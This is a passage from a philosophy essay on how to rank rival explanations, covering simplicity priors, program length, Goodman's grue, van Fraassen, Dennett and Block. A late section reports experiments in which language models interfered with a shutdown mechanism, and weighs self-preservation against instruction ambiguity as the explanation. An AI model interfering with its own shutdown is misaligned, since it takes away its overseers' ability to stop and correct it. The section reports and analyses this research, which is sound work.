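This scheme plausibly explains some bad reasoning. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that conspiracy theories often do very well on descriptiveness and co-explanation, because they account for odd details that the official story leaves unexplained and connect facts that look unrelated. They also unify, by attributing everything to hidden plotters. People who believe them tend to give too little weight to simplicity or to background reasons for trusting institutions. The scheme also fits some evidence about ordinary judgement. In an experiment that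 Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite, people diagnosed diseases in imaginary aliens. Their preferences were consistent with valuing descriptiveness and subtracting a fixed penalty for elaborate explanations, as a prior for simplicity would. However, a canonical score would have to specify how people ought to judge explanations, and this experiment shows only how they do.

On that question, Wojtowicz and DeDeo recommend giving all the parts equal weight. This constrains the ranking less than it seems to, because the theoretical values can be any functions of the explanation. Suppose an observer cares more about simplicity and doubles every length before turning it into a prior. The totals become 36.5 for B and 35.7 for C, so C wins. This observer has broken no rule of probability and still gives the two terms of Bayes' rule equal weight, but the pluralist's free weight is now part of the prior. Wojtowicz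 and DeDeo accept that the right measure of simplicity will generally depend on context, and say that what makes a weighting virtuous varies between contexts.

Bayes' rule determines how to weigh the criteria against each other only once the observer has chosen a prior. Some philosophers also hope that the rule offers a way around Arrow's theorem, but even then the observer would still have to choose the prior. A canonical score therefore requires a canonical prior, and the most ambitious proposal derives one from the lengths of computer programs.

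### Simplicity in which language?

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line loop prints it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. In the third, zeros are about four times as common as ones, but the bits otherwise follow no pattern. Because of this imbalance, a program of about 7,200 bits can print the string.

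Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a prior in 1964. If you feed random bits to a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program, a particular program *p* of length |*p*| turns up with probability 2^−|*p*|. Solomonoff's prior for a string is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs whose output begins with that string. Short programs contribute most, so the prior favours strings that a short program can produce, but every computable pattern gets some probability. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every string. In practice, statisticians use restricted codes instead, such as a code for polynomials.

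The obvious objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a small example from Rogers, one rule multiplies a number by 8, and another multiplies it by 3 twice. In a language with basic operations for "multiply by 8" and "multiply by 3", the first rule takes one operation and the second takes two. In a language with "multiply by 2" in place of "multiply by 8", the first rule takes three operations and the second still takes two. So each rule is simpler in one of the languages.

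Defenders of program length answer with the *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proved. For any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that

|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every string *x*,

where *K*ᵤ(*x*) is the complexity of *x* in language *U*. The proof is short. A programmer can write an interpreter for *V* in *U*. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in *V* gives a program in *U* with the same output, so switching to *U* adds at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction. Since *c* does not depend on *x*, it becomes negligible for very long strings.

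The robot's record is short. B beats C by only 6.2 bits, while an interpreter for an ordinary programming language usually takes thousands. Grünwald points out that with any small sample, the winner may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax. A much smaller difference than a new programming language can change the robot's ranking. If the observer's language has no short word for "lamp", and describing a lamp takes ten more bits, B's total rises to 36.5 and D's to 41.3. C stays at 32.7, which makes it the best explanation and about 14 times as probable as B.

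Pluralists face the same problem, because they also need a measure of simplicity. B dominated D only because B was shorter in the observer's language. A language with a single short word for "towards the lamp, except at every seventh junction" could make D shorter than B. D would still make one more error than B, so neither would dominate the other.

### What more data can settle

If the constant is fixed, the natural reply is to collect more data. Suppose the robot passes 400 junctions and the error rates stay the same, so that B makes 40 errors and C makes 100. Specifying which turns were errors now takes about 184 bits for B and about 320 for C. B scores much better even if "lamp" takes ten extra bits to encode.

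At these error rates, B gains about a third of a bit on C at each junction, so B needs about three more junctions to overtake C for each extra bit that a language uses to encode "lamp". With ten extra bits, B overtakes C after a little over 50 junctions in total, and with a thousand, after about 3,000. Two observers with different languages will therefore eventually agree that B is better than C, though they may stop watching before then.

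A similar guarantee holds for prediction. Someone who uses Solomonoff's prior to predict a sequence that follows a computable rule will make a limited number of errors, and the limit is proportional to the complexity of the sequence. Changing the language therefore changes the limit only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that we can choose a universal machine on which every program is longer than *m* bits, for any *m*. The theorem then doesn't guarantee fewer than *m* errors, so it is no use to an observer who makes only *m* predictions.

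More data can't distinguish two hypotheses that give the same probability to every possible observation. Their likelihoods are always equal, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at the ratio of their priors, and any preference between them comes entirely from the priors. The robot with two crossed sensors and the robot with a map may be such a pair for someone who sees only their turns.

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a related problem, which he called the new riddle of induction. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

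Let "lampdoor" mean the lamp at the robot's first 40 junctions and the nearest door from then on. "The robot turns towards the lampdoor" makes the same four errors as B. It is longer in English because we have to spell out the switch. If that takes 15 bits, B's prior is about 33,000 times as high. But someone could speak a language in which "lampdoor" is a basic word, along with "doorlamp", which means the nearest door at the first 40 junctions and the lamp from then on. This speaker has to define our "lamp" as the lampdoor at the first 40 junctions and the doorlamp from then on. In that language, B is the longer explanation because it has to spell out a switch, so the prior favours its rival.

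The turn at junction 41 may well distinguish these two explanations, but there will still be another that switches at junction 42, or at 400. Whenever the observer has to predict, some rival explanations fit all the past turns equally well, and only the prior can rank them.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo face a milder form of this problem. In their example, doctors explain patients' temperature and blood oxygen. If the doctors replaced temperature with temperature minus oxygen, one of the explanations would lose some co-explanation and gain an equal amount of descriptiveness. So the choice of variables affects how the fit is divided between these two virtues, but not how well the explanation fits overall. Simplicity may change with the variables, because it belongs to the prior, and a relationship that is simple in one set of variables may be complicated in another. Wojtowicz and DeDeo leave open what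 determines the variables.

### When the judge has to act

A bad prior can do more lasting damage if the judge's beliefs determine what data the judge sees. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its surroundings with a prior like Solomonoff's and takes whichever action has the highest expected reward. They show that there is no invariance theorem for this agent.

Their proof uses what they call a *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy, they construct a prior that gives most of its weight to a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. As long as the agent follows the policy, this world predicts the same observations as the ordinary mixture of worlds, so the evidence never counts against it. If the adjustable parameter ε is set to 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that any departure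 would end all reward, and it keeps following the policy unless it expects to earn less than 1% of the maximum reward by doing so. The policy can be very poor. In a guessing game, for instance, the agent can go on getting only a third of its guesses right, when tossing a coin would get half.

An observer who only watches the robot isn't in this position, because the robot makes the same turns whatever the observer believes. But an observer who chooses experiments may be. One who is almost certain that taping over a sensor would wreck the robot will never try it, and so will never find out that the robot would have survived.

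### The search for a natural language

The difficulty would disappear if one language were the natural one for measuring simplicity. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to define such a language. Each universal machine can simulate any other by running an interpreter. Müller imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with moves that need shorter interpreters being more likely, and asked how often one would visit each machine in the long run. The natural machines would be the ones visited most, but no stable set of long-run frequencies exists.

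Another suggestion is to accept only machines with a short interpreter on some ordinary reference machine, and perhaps to require the reverse as well. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the reference machine. Going by their figures, the rule could also admit a very bad machine, the one behind the dogmatic prior. Running the reference machine on that machine takes at most −log₂ ε extra bits (rounded up), which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on how complicated the reference machine and the dogmatic policy are, so it can be small if both are simple.

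We also cannot avoid the choice by demanding agreement in every case. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy is better than any other if "better" means doing at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. This is because, for any two policies, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. The same seems to hold for simplicity. Someone can design a language that makes any given explanation very short, so no explanation is at least as short as another in every language.

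Goodman's own answer was less formal. He thought we rightly prefer "green" to "grue" because people have successfully used "green" in many past predictions, and he called such words *entrenched*. This describes our practice well, but it makes the ranking depend on the history of a language, so speakers whose language had a different history could get a different ranking.

Grünwald thinks the charge of arbitrariness fails against refined MDL, which prescribes a particular code. He has a good case when there are only a few rival families. If the observer had decided in advance to compare only two explanations, "towards the lamp" and "always left", each with an unknown error rate, then naming either would take one bit. The length of the word "lamp" would not matter, and B would win because it makes fewer errors. However, someone has to choose which families to compare, and Grünwald warns that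 the method works only for a finite number of well-behaved families. Comparing infinitely many requires a partial return to two-part codes.

This suggests that the bits needed for a word, such as the ten extra for "lamp", are better understood as a record of which alternatives the observer took seriously. Suppose that before seeing any turns, the observer was equally willing to consider 1,024 features of the building, such as lamps, doors, windows and carpets. Picking one of them takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits in any language. If the lamp was the only feature the observer had in mind, picking it takes no bits. Two observers who know different things about robots can have good reasons to differ about which alternatives to take seriously. If they know the same things and still differ, neither has a reason under Bayes' rule to change.

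### Does simplicity itself help prediction?

One could still defend a preference for short explanations by showing that they predict better. Grünwald describes MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data, which doesn't require the world to be simple. This is his reply to critics of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, who ask why simple models should be any good in a complicated world. If the true relationship between two quantities is an exponential curve and the available hypotheses are all polynomials, MDL will select a low-degree polynomial when there are few points and higher degrees as more arrive, getting closer to the true curve. Picking the best-fitting polynomial of any degree from a small sample would fit the noise and could predict new points very badly.

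The strategy works because a short rule is unlikely to fit well by luck. Suppose that the robot really tosses a fair coin at every junction. Any given rule then has about a 1 in 10.8 million chance of making four errors or fewer in 40 turns. At most 1,024 rules are exactly 10 bits long, so the chance that any of them does so well is at most about 1 in 10,500. There may be a million rules of 20 bits, which raises this limit to about 1 in 10. At 40 bits, some list is certain to fit perfectly.

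The rules' shortness matters to the argument only because there are few short rules. The argument works equally well for any 1,024 rules that the observer picks before seeing the turns, even if each takes a page to write out. It also assumes that later junctions resemble earlier ones in the respects the rules mention, and we don't know whether they do in the case of "lampdoor".

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, argues for a stronger conclusion, that simplicity has no causal influence on how well a hypothesis generalises. He represents a hypothesis as a set of facts from some vocabulary and measures its complexity by the number of facts in the set. He compares this with the hypothesis's *weakness*, which is the number of statements in the vocabulary's language that contain all its facts. A weaker hypothesis constrains less. If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, we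 can replace any hypothesis with a single fact that has the same consequences, so all hypotheses are equally simple, although their weakness can still differ.

According to Bennett, simple hypotheses seem to generalise well because living things and engineers use limited vocabularies suited to their tasks, and weak hypotheses tend to be short in these vocabularies. If so, weakness explains both why these hypotheses are short and why they predict well. He reports that in earlier experiments, choosing the weakest hypothesis instead of the simplest improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110% to 500%.

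These results are some evidence that length stands in for something else, which fits the counting argument above. But they don't give us a score that is independent of the choice of language. Bennett's proof that weakness is the best guide assumes that all tasks definable in the vocabulary are equally likely, and a hypothesis's weakness depends on which other statements the vocabulary can express. An observer who ranked the robot's explanations by weakness would still have to decide whether the vocabulary should contain "lamp" or "lampdoor".

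## The view that the best explanation depends on its purpose

Some people think that "the best explanation of the robot's turns", like "the best tool", is incomplete until somebody says what it is for. People who rank explanations by probability or code length instead assume that everyone who asks for the best explanation wants the same thing.

### Explanations as answers

Van Fraassen gives the best-known statement of this view in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express different questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than somebody else, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve. "He was hungry" is a good answer to the third question but a bad answer to the second, because another fruit would have fed him equally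 well.

Van Fraassen therefore identifies a why-question with three things:

*Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩.

*P* is the *topic*, the fact to explain. *X* is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes *P*. *R* is the *relevance relation*, which specifies the kind of reason the questioner wants. Someone who answers "because *a*" claims that *P* is true, that the other members of *X* are false, and that *a* is true and is the kind of reason wanted. The context has to supply *X* and *R*, because neither follows from the event or from scientific theory.

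The contrast class can determine whether a question has an answer. Only people with untreated syphilis get the disease paresis, and most of them never do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not, a doctor can reply that he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone in the son's club also had untreated syphilis, and a member asks why the son got paresis when the others did not, the doctor has no answer.

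The relevance relation also matters. A father who asks his son why the porch light is on usually wants an answer like "we are expecting company". If they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, he wants to hear about the switch.

Van Fraassen also borrows a case from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, in which someone dies in a road accident. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to defective brakes, and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the brakes as given and considers what would have happened without the shrubbery, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and considers what would have happened with better brakes. Van Fraassen says that in a certain sense these answers "cannot be combined", because nobody can vary the brakes and hold them fixed at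 the same time.

He is right about any single comparison, but both conclusions can be true, since better brakes would have prevented the death and so would a clear view. A complete account of the accident could include both facts. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, discuss Peter Railton's proposal of an "ideal explanatory text" containing everything objectively relevant to an event. An ordinary explanation gives us some information about this text. Van Fraassen would reply that a being who knew everything but had no particular interests would have all the information needed for explanations, but no explanation. As Lloyd and Anderson argue, Railton and van Fraassen can still agree about which requests for explanation to accept, what to say in reply, and how to judge the reply.

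### Could anything explain anything?

If questioners can choose any relevance relation, they can apparently make any fact relevant to any other. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, imagine someone who asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and wants an astrological answer. A true description of the planets' positions would then seem to count as an explanation. They conclude that on van Fraassen's theory "almost anything can explain almost anything", unless he accepts that theories have some objective merit beyond fitting the observable facts.

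Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen had already restricted the choice. He requires a factor to be relevant according to accepted science before anyone can select it based on their interests. Astrology is not accepted science, so he can reject the question about Kennedy.

This answers the objection as stated, but it makes the restriction depend on what people accept. Lloyd and Anderson allow that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding the stars should not reject the question. A community with a bad theory of robots could therefore accept bad explanations of what robots do. To criticise those explanations, we need something besides the questioner's purpose and the community's theory, such as how well the explanations predict.

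### Dennett on patterns and noise

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict how something will behave. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat it as an agent that acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. We take the *design stance* when we assume that it will work as it was designed to, and the *physical stance* when we calculate what it will do from the laws of physics.

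Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares how much work these stances take, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one fixed rule. In principle, one could build a chess computer out of these cells. Someone who applies the rule to every cell will predict the computer's next move perfectly, but will have to track a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who assumes that the computer is trying to win only has to find a good chess move, but will sometimes be wrong because the program plays imperfectly.

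Dennett uses a simpler case to approach the question of whether the beliefs and desires are really there if this shortcut works. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars, but random noise interfered with the printing. The noise levels were 1%, 10%, 25% (in two frames), 33% and 50%. At 50%, the bars had disappeared.

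We can send someone an exact copy of a frame by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the bars and then listing the dots that break the pattern. Dennett gives no lengths for the second method, but we can calculate them with the code we used for the robot's errors, if we take 1% noise to mean that 1% of the dots have the wrong colour.

| Noise | Dots that break the pattern | Bits to list them |
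|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 80 |
| 10% | 90 | 427 |
| 25% | 225 | 735 |
| 33% | 297 | 828 |
| 50% | 450 | 905 |

These figures include about 10 bits to state how many dots are wrong. Describing the bars might take another 30. The total is then below 900 bits for every frame except the one with 50% noise. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. By this test the bars are real at 33% noise but not at 50%, even though the same program made both frames.

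People don't always want an exact copy of a frame. Someone who cares how noisy a frame is, but not where the noise falls, can send the message "bars with 25% noise", and the two frames with 25% noise count as the same pattern. Someone who wants the noise removed, as a copy-editor does, can send just "bars". Either message takes at most about 40 bits, compared with about 765 for an exact copy of a frame with 25% noise.

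Dennett then imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones relies on the bars and accepts a high error rate. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5% of the time, but has to do far more calculation. Suppose Jones is wrong 33% of the time and each bet is one pound at even odds. Jones then makes 34 pence per bet on average and Brown makes 90, so Jones will earn more if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one. Dennett thinks that both patterns are real, since both bettors do better than chance, and that there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong.

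Dennett extends this to the interpretation of people. Jones and Brown each attribute beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their interpretations agree in outline but sometimes lead to different predictions. For example, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, his interpretation looks closer to the truth. But Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong, for instance about what Ella would order at a restaurant, and each can explain his own failures as noise. Dennett claims that both interpretations could remain compact and reliable in the long run, and that no deeper fact would determine which of them describes what Ella really believes. An observer would then have to choose between them on practical grounds.

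Dennett contrasts this with the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which the philosopher Donald Davidson used as a model for rival interpretations. The two scales always give equivalent temperatures, whereas Brown and Jones would place different bets.

Dennett argues only that such a case is possible, and it would have to meet demanding conditions. If Brown did better on grave decisions and Jones did better on meals, an observer could use each interpretation where it works and predict better than either man. So the errors must follow no pattern that anyone could exploit. If one interpretation made fewer errors in the long run, it would eventually have the shorter code length, although an observer might still prefer the other because it was easier to use. Some realists would add that facts about Ella's brain could settle the choice between the interpretations even if both predicted equally well.

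### Three people and one robot

A porter who wants to know which way the robot will turn next on its usual round may do best with the 30-bit timetable, if the timetable keeps making two errors in 40 turns while B ("the robot turns towards the lamp") keeps making four. A decorator who wants to move the lamp needs to know what the robot will do afterwards. The timetable is no help with this, because it gives the same turns wherever the lamp is, while B predicts that the turns will change. A technician repairing the robot needs to know that each of its two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side.

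In van Fraassen's terms, the decorator and the technician ask questions with different contrasts. The decorator asks why the robot turned left at a junction rather than right, and the answer is that the lamp was on the left. The technician asks why the robot turns towards the lamp rather than driving past it, and the answer is how it is wired. The decorator takes the wiring as given and varies the lamp, while the technician does the opposite.

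These three people can prefer different explanations without disagreeing about anything. If the decorator took over the technician's job, she would want to know about the wiring too. Kuhn's scientists, by contrast, share the aim of finding a good theory, but they choose different theories because they interpret or weigh the same criteria differently.

### Useful or correct?

One objection is that this view is about which explanation is useful, when the question was which is correct. C ("the robot always turns left") may be the best explanation for someone with three seconds to memorise a rule, but it is still wrong about ten turns.

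Van Fraassen makes the same distinction. He says that caring more about one sort of question than another is no reason to think that a theory which answers more of those questions is more likely to be true. He also accepts that Newton explained the tides, although Newton's theory is not correct. So his view doesn't make truth depend on anyone's purpose, but it gives little help to an observer deciding which explanation of the robot to believe. That observer still has to weigh the evidence, and van Fraassen would not count simplicity as a reason for belief, since he finds it absurd to think the world is more likely to be simple than complicated.

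Dennett replies that usefulness in prediction depends on what the world is like. Sailors off the coast of Maine do better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart shows the hazards accurately. Astrologers also have an elaborate system of patterns, but according to Dennett nobody has got rich by betting on them, only by selling them to others. This is a good answer to the view that useful patterns depend only on the observer, but it gives no way to choose between patterns that all predict well.

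### Does a purpose determine the ranking?

One could argue that although purposes differ, each has its own canonical score, and this is sometimes true. Suppose the observer must send the robot's record by radio at a penny a bit and pay a fine for every wrong turn. The fine in pence is then the weight *w* in the earlier score, so the prices determine which explanation is best.

Most purposes don't determine how much weight each merit of an explanation should get. In van Fraassen's theory, even when the question is completely fixed, several things still matter in judging an answer: how probable it is, how strongly it favours the fact being explained over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. Sometimes irrelevance settles the comparison. In one of his examples, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women tend to apply to departments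 with lower admission rates. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate. If someone asks why the university rejected Janet, "she applied to study history" is a better answer than "she is a woman", because once we know the department, her sex doesn't change the probability that she was rejected.

Van Fraassen has no general formula for weighing an answer's probability against how strongly it favours the topic, and he doubts the value of combining everything into a "single-valued measurement". Even favouring the topic has more than one aspect, which he illustrates with a topic and 999 alternatives. Before the answer, the topic and nine of the alternatives each have a probability of 0.099, and the other 990 alternatives share the remaining 0.01. After the answer, the topic has a probability of 0.090 and each alternative has about 0.001. The topic has become slightly less probable,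 but it is now about 99 times as probable as any alternative. Van Fraassen thinks the answer favours the topic, though a judge who looked only at whether the topic had become more probable would disagree.

In this example, one of van Fraassen's two measures of favouring improves and the other worsens. He says that the lowest odds of the topic against any alternative should increase, and that the number of alternatives at those odds should decrease. The lowest odds increase from 1 to about 99, but the number of alternatives at those odds also increases, from 9 to 999. The odds improve so much that few people would hesitate to say that the topic is favoured. If the changes were smaller, a judge would have to decide how much weight to give each measure, and the question doesn't determine this.

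The technician also has to choose how to weigh several criteria. A good explanation for repairing the robot should lead to a quick diagnosis, rarely lead to replacing the wrong part, and be easy to teach to a new colleague. Two technicians with the same faulty robot may weigh these criteria differently. A defender of the view can reply that the technicians have slightly different purposes, and can keep dividing purposes until each has exactly one ranking. But the weights are then part of the description of the purpose, so the claim that the purpose determines the ranking is trivially true.

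## The view that the true cause decides

Realists about explanation hold that an explanation of behaviour is correct if it describes what produced the behaviour, which doesn't depend on what people want from an explanation. Two technicians repairing the same robot may want different things from an explanation, but the robot's wiring is the same for both. Fitting the behaviour well and being short are evidence that an explanation is correct, but an explanation can do both and still be wrong.

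Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds in the early twentieth century, answered arithmetic problems by stamping a hoof. "Hans can do arithmetic" was a short explanation that predicted his answers well. But his trainer was unknowingly cueing him by breathing out at the right moment, as Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) recount in *Lessons from a Chimp*. For a realist, the arithmetical explanation was wrong even when nobody had a better one.

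### Likely explanations and lovely ones

If the aim is to find the true cause, it isn't obvious why simplicity or scope should matter. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, answers by separating two senses of "best". The *likeliest* explanation is the one that is most probably correct. The *loveliest* is the one that would give us the most understanding if it were correct. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely to be correct, but it gives us almost no understanding.

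Lipton claims that scientists use an explanation's loveliness as a guide to how likely it is to be true. An explanation is lovelier if it covers more phenomena, predicts them more precisely, describes a mechanism, connects facts that looked unrelated, or simplifies our picture of the world.

This describes how scientists judge. Lipton treats whether they judge well as a separate question, which realists also need to answer. It is harder to answer for some of these features than for others. Suppose one observer says that the robot steers by light, and another says that it steers by light using two crossed sensors. The second explanation is lovelier because it gives a mechanism, but it can't be more probable, because the first is true whenever the second is.

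Lipton can reply that these two explanations don't compete. A scientist can accept both the dormative power and a molecular account of what opium does, and the observer can likewise accept both accounts of the robot. Loveliness is only supposed to help us choose between explanations that can't both be true. Even there, a critic can say that probability theory is enough to justify the choice. A precise prediction is unlikely to come true by luck, so its success is strong evidence for the explanation, whether or not the explanation gives us any understanding.

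### A machine that matches a thinker

Clever Hans would have behaved differently if his trainer had left. But Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even if two systems would behave identically in every possible test, one could be intelligent and the other not, because they process information differently.

Block's example is a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers have listed every conversation a person could have with it in an hour, up to each point where it must reply, and written a sensible reply for each. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Nobody could build it, because even if the person had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the list would have to cover 10⁶⁰ conversations. But Block's argument only requires that the machine be possible in principle. He thinks that it would converse as sensibly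 as a person and have no intelligence at all.

Suppose the programmers always stored the reply that one of them, Anna, would have given. A detailed account of Anna's beliefs and ways of reasoning would predict every reply the machine makes, and it would be far shorter than the list of stored replies. The false explanation, that the machine reasons as Anna does, would therefore dominate the true one, because it would be simpler and equal in accuracy and scope.

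*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, Block hasn't shown that intelligence depends on those processes. But "it works out its replies" is still false of a machine that looks them up, whether or not we call it intelligent.

Rogers would not count this against an explanation. In his comment *A note on judging explanations*, he prefers a simple algorithm with the right effects to the one a robot actually runs, and he adds that discovering the real algorithm would not change how good an explanation is judged to be. He says he is concerned only with accounting for the behaviour, so he and Block don't really contradict each other. They would contradict each other only if someone used Rogers's ranking to decide what is going on inside the robot.

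Block thinks that some differences in mechanism don't matter. He imagines Martians who behave just like us but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. A realist who follows him therefore has to say which facts about the cause an explanation must get right.

### Moving the lamp

Most rival explanations, unlike Block's pair, differ about what would happen if something changed, even though they fit the same observations. Lipton's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor who investigated childbed fever, an often fatal disease. Almost all the women who caught it were in one of his hospital's two maternity wards. This ruled out explanations that applied equally to both wards, such as an epidemic in the surrounding districts. Semmelweis noticed that medical students came straight from autopsies to examine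 women, but only in the affected ward. He made the students disinfect their hands, and women in that ward stopped catching the fever.

The robot's observer can do something similar by moving the lamp. This requires reading the explanations as claims about causes. According to A, the robot replays a stored list of turns. According to B, it steers by the lamp, with a 10% chance of error at each junction. C can't be literally true, since the robot has already turned right ten times, but the robot may have a 75% chance of turning left at each junction, wherever the lamp is.

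Suppose the observer moves the lamp at each junction to the opposite side, sends the robot round again, and counts how many of the 40 turns are the same as before. A predicts all 40. C predicts about 25, because two independent turns by such a robot agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. B predicts about 7. These numbers are far enough apart that the observer can tell the explanations apart with one run, without deciding how many bits an error is worth.

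If the count is 7, many explanations remain, because an experiment rules out only those that predicted a different result. This one rules out stored coordinates, since a robot using them would have driven to the lamp's old position. But a robot with a camera and a continually updated map would follow the lamp just as one with two crossed sensors does. The robot may also be steering by light or by warmth, which the observer can test with a heater that gives no light.

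### Language models that interfered with being shut down

In 2025, researchers disagreed about an explanation of this kind for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Palisade Research had given models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some models did so in up to 97% of trials.

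One explanation is that the models want to survive. Another is that they had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and weren't told clearly which took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compared these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They varied what the model Gemini 2.5 Pro was told and ran 1,000 trials of each version.

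| Version | Share of trials in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with the news that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

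If the model had an overriding aim to survive, it should have resisted when it was about to be wiped and when its work was done. It never resisted in 1,000 trials, so the true rate of resistance in those conditions is probably below 0.3%. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 trials of each of the last three versions.

The 7% figure exaggerates the resistance, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. The clearer instructions set the priority and also explained how to comply, because the model had sometimes taken doing nothing to be the right response. That explanation may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%. In 89% of the failures that followed a warning, the model's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so its behaviour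 may be a poor guide to what it would do if it treated the threat as real.

Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation either. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade had already tried four increasingly firm instructions, the last of which put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". This reduced interference by OpenAI's models but did not end it. A human reader would hardly find that last instruction ambiguous. When the Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording, it also worked less well than their own. They concluded that models are very sensitive to wording and that this setting is too noisy to measure a mild preference for survival. They did not rule out such a preference.

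The experiments count strongly against an overriding wish to survive, at least in these models and this setting. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper attributes the behaviour to unfinished tasks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review, adds that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might count as evidence against widespread resistance.

The remaining disagreement is about simplicity and about when two explanations are really one, not about the experimental results, which everyone involved accepted. Commenters on the Google DeepMind post argued about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to do some of the same things, such as staying switched on. One commenter proposed that the models recognise this reason but give more weight to explicit instructions. Another replied that a model avoids shutdown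 only because it would prevent the particular task it has just received, so a general tendency to self-preservation is a needless complication. A further reply argued that the general tendency is just the same reasoning applied to more tasks.

Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers too readily see goals in such behaviour, and compare this with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. In his longest "sentence", Nim used sixteen signs to beg repeatedly for an orange. Terrace suggested that Nim had simply learned that more signing brought treats sooner.

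One proposed control for the shutdown experiments is to tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another dessert is better. If the model wavers as much as it does over a shutdown, the conflict alone may explain the behaviour, without the threat to the model. This would complement the Google DeepMind control, which kept the shutdown and removed the conflict.

Summerfield and colleagues also appeal to parsimony, the principle that we shouldn't attribute behaviour to complex cognitive processes when a simpler explanation is available. "Simpler" here means a less elaborate process, not just a shorter statement, since "it wants to survive" is about as short as "it is following the other instruction". That is a sensible starting point, but an agent's real processes can be elaborate, and well-controlled experiments have to be able to show when they are.

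### Looking inside

Only someone who opened Block's machine could tell it from a thinker. Small artificial neural networks are a good test of whether looking inside leads to one answer, because researchers can read every number in them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute this function as "*a* or *b*, but not both", or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". Méloux and colleagues asked which steps the network used and where in it they took place.

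In one of their two searches, they ran each part of the network that linked inputs to output as if it were a complete network. They found 85 parts, or *circuits*, that gave every answer correctly. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logical steps that matched the units' activity, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

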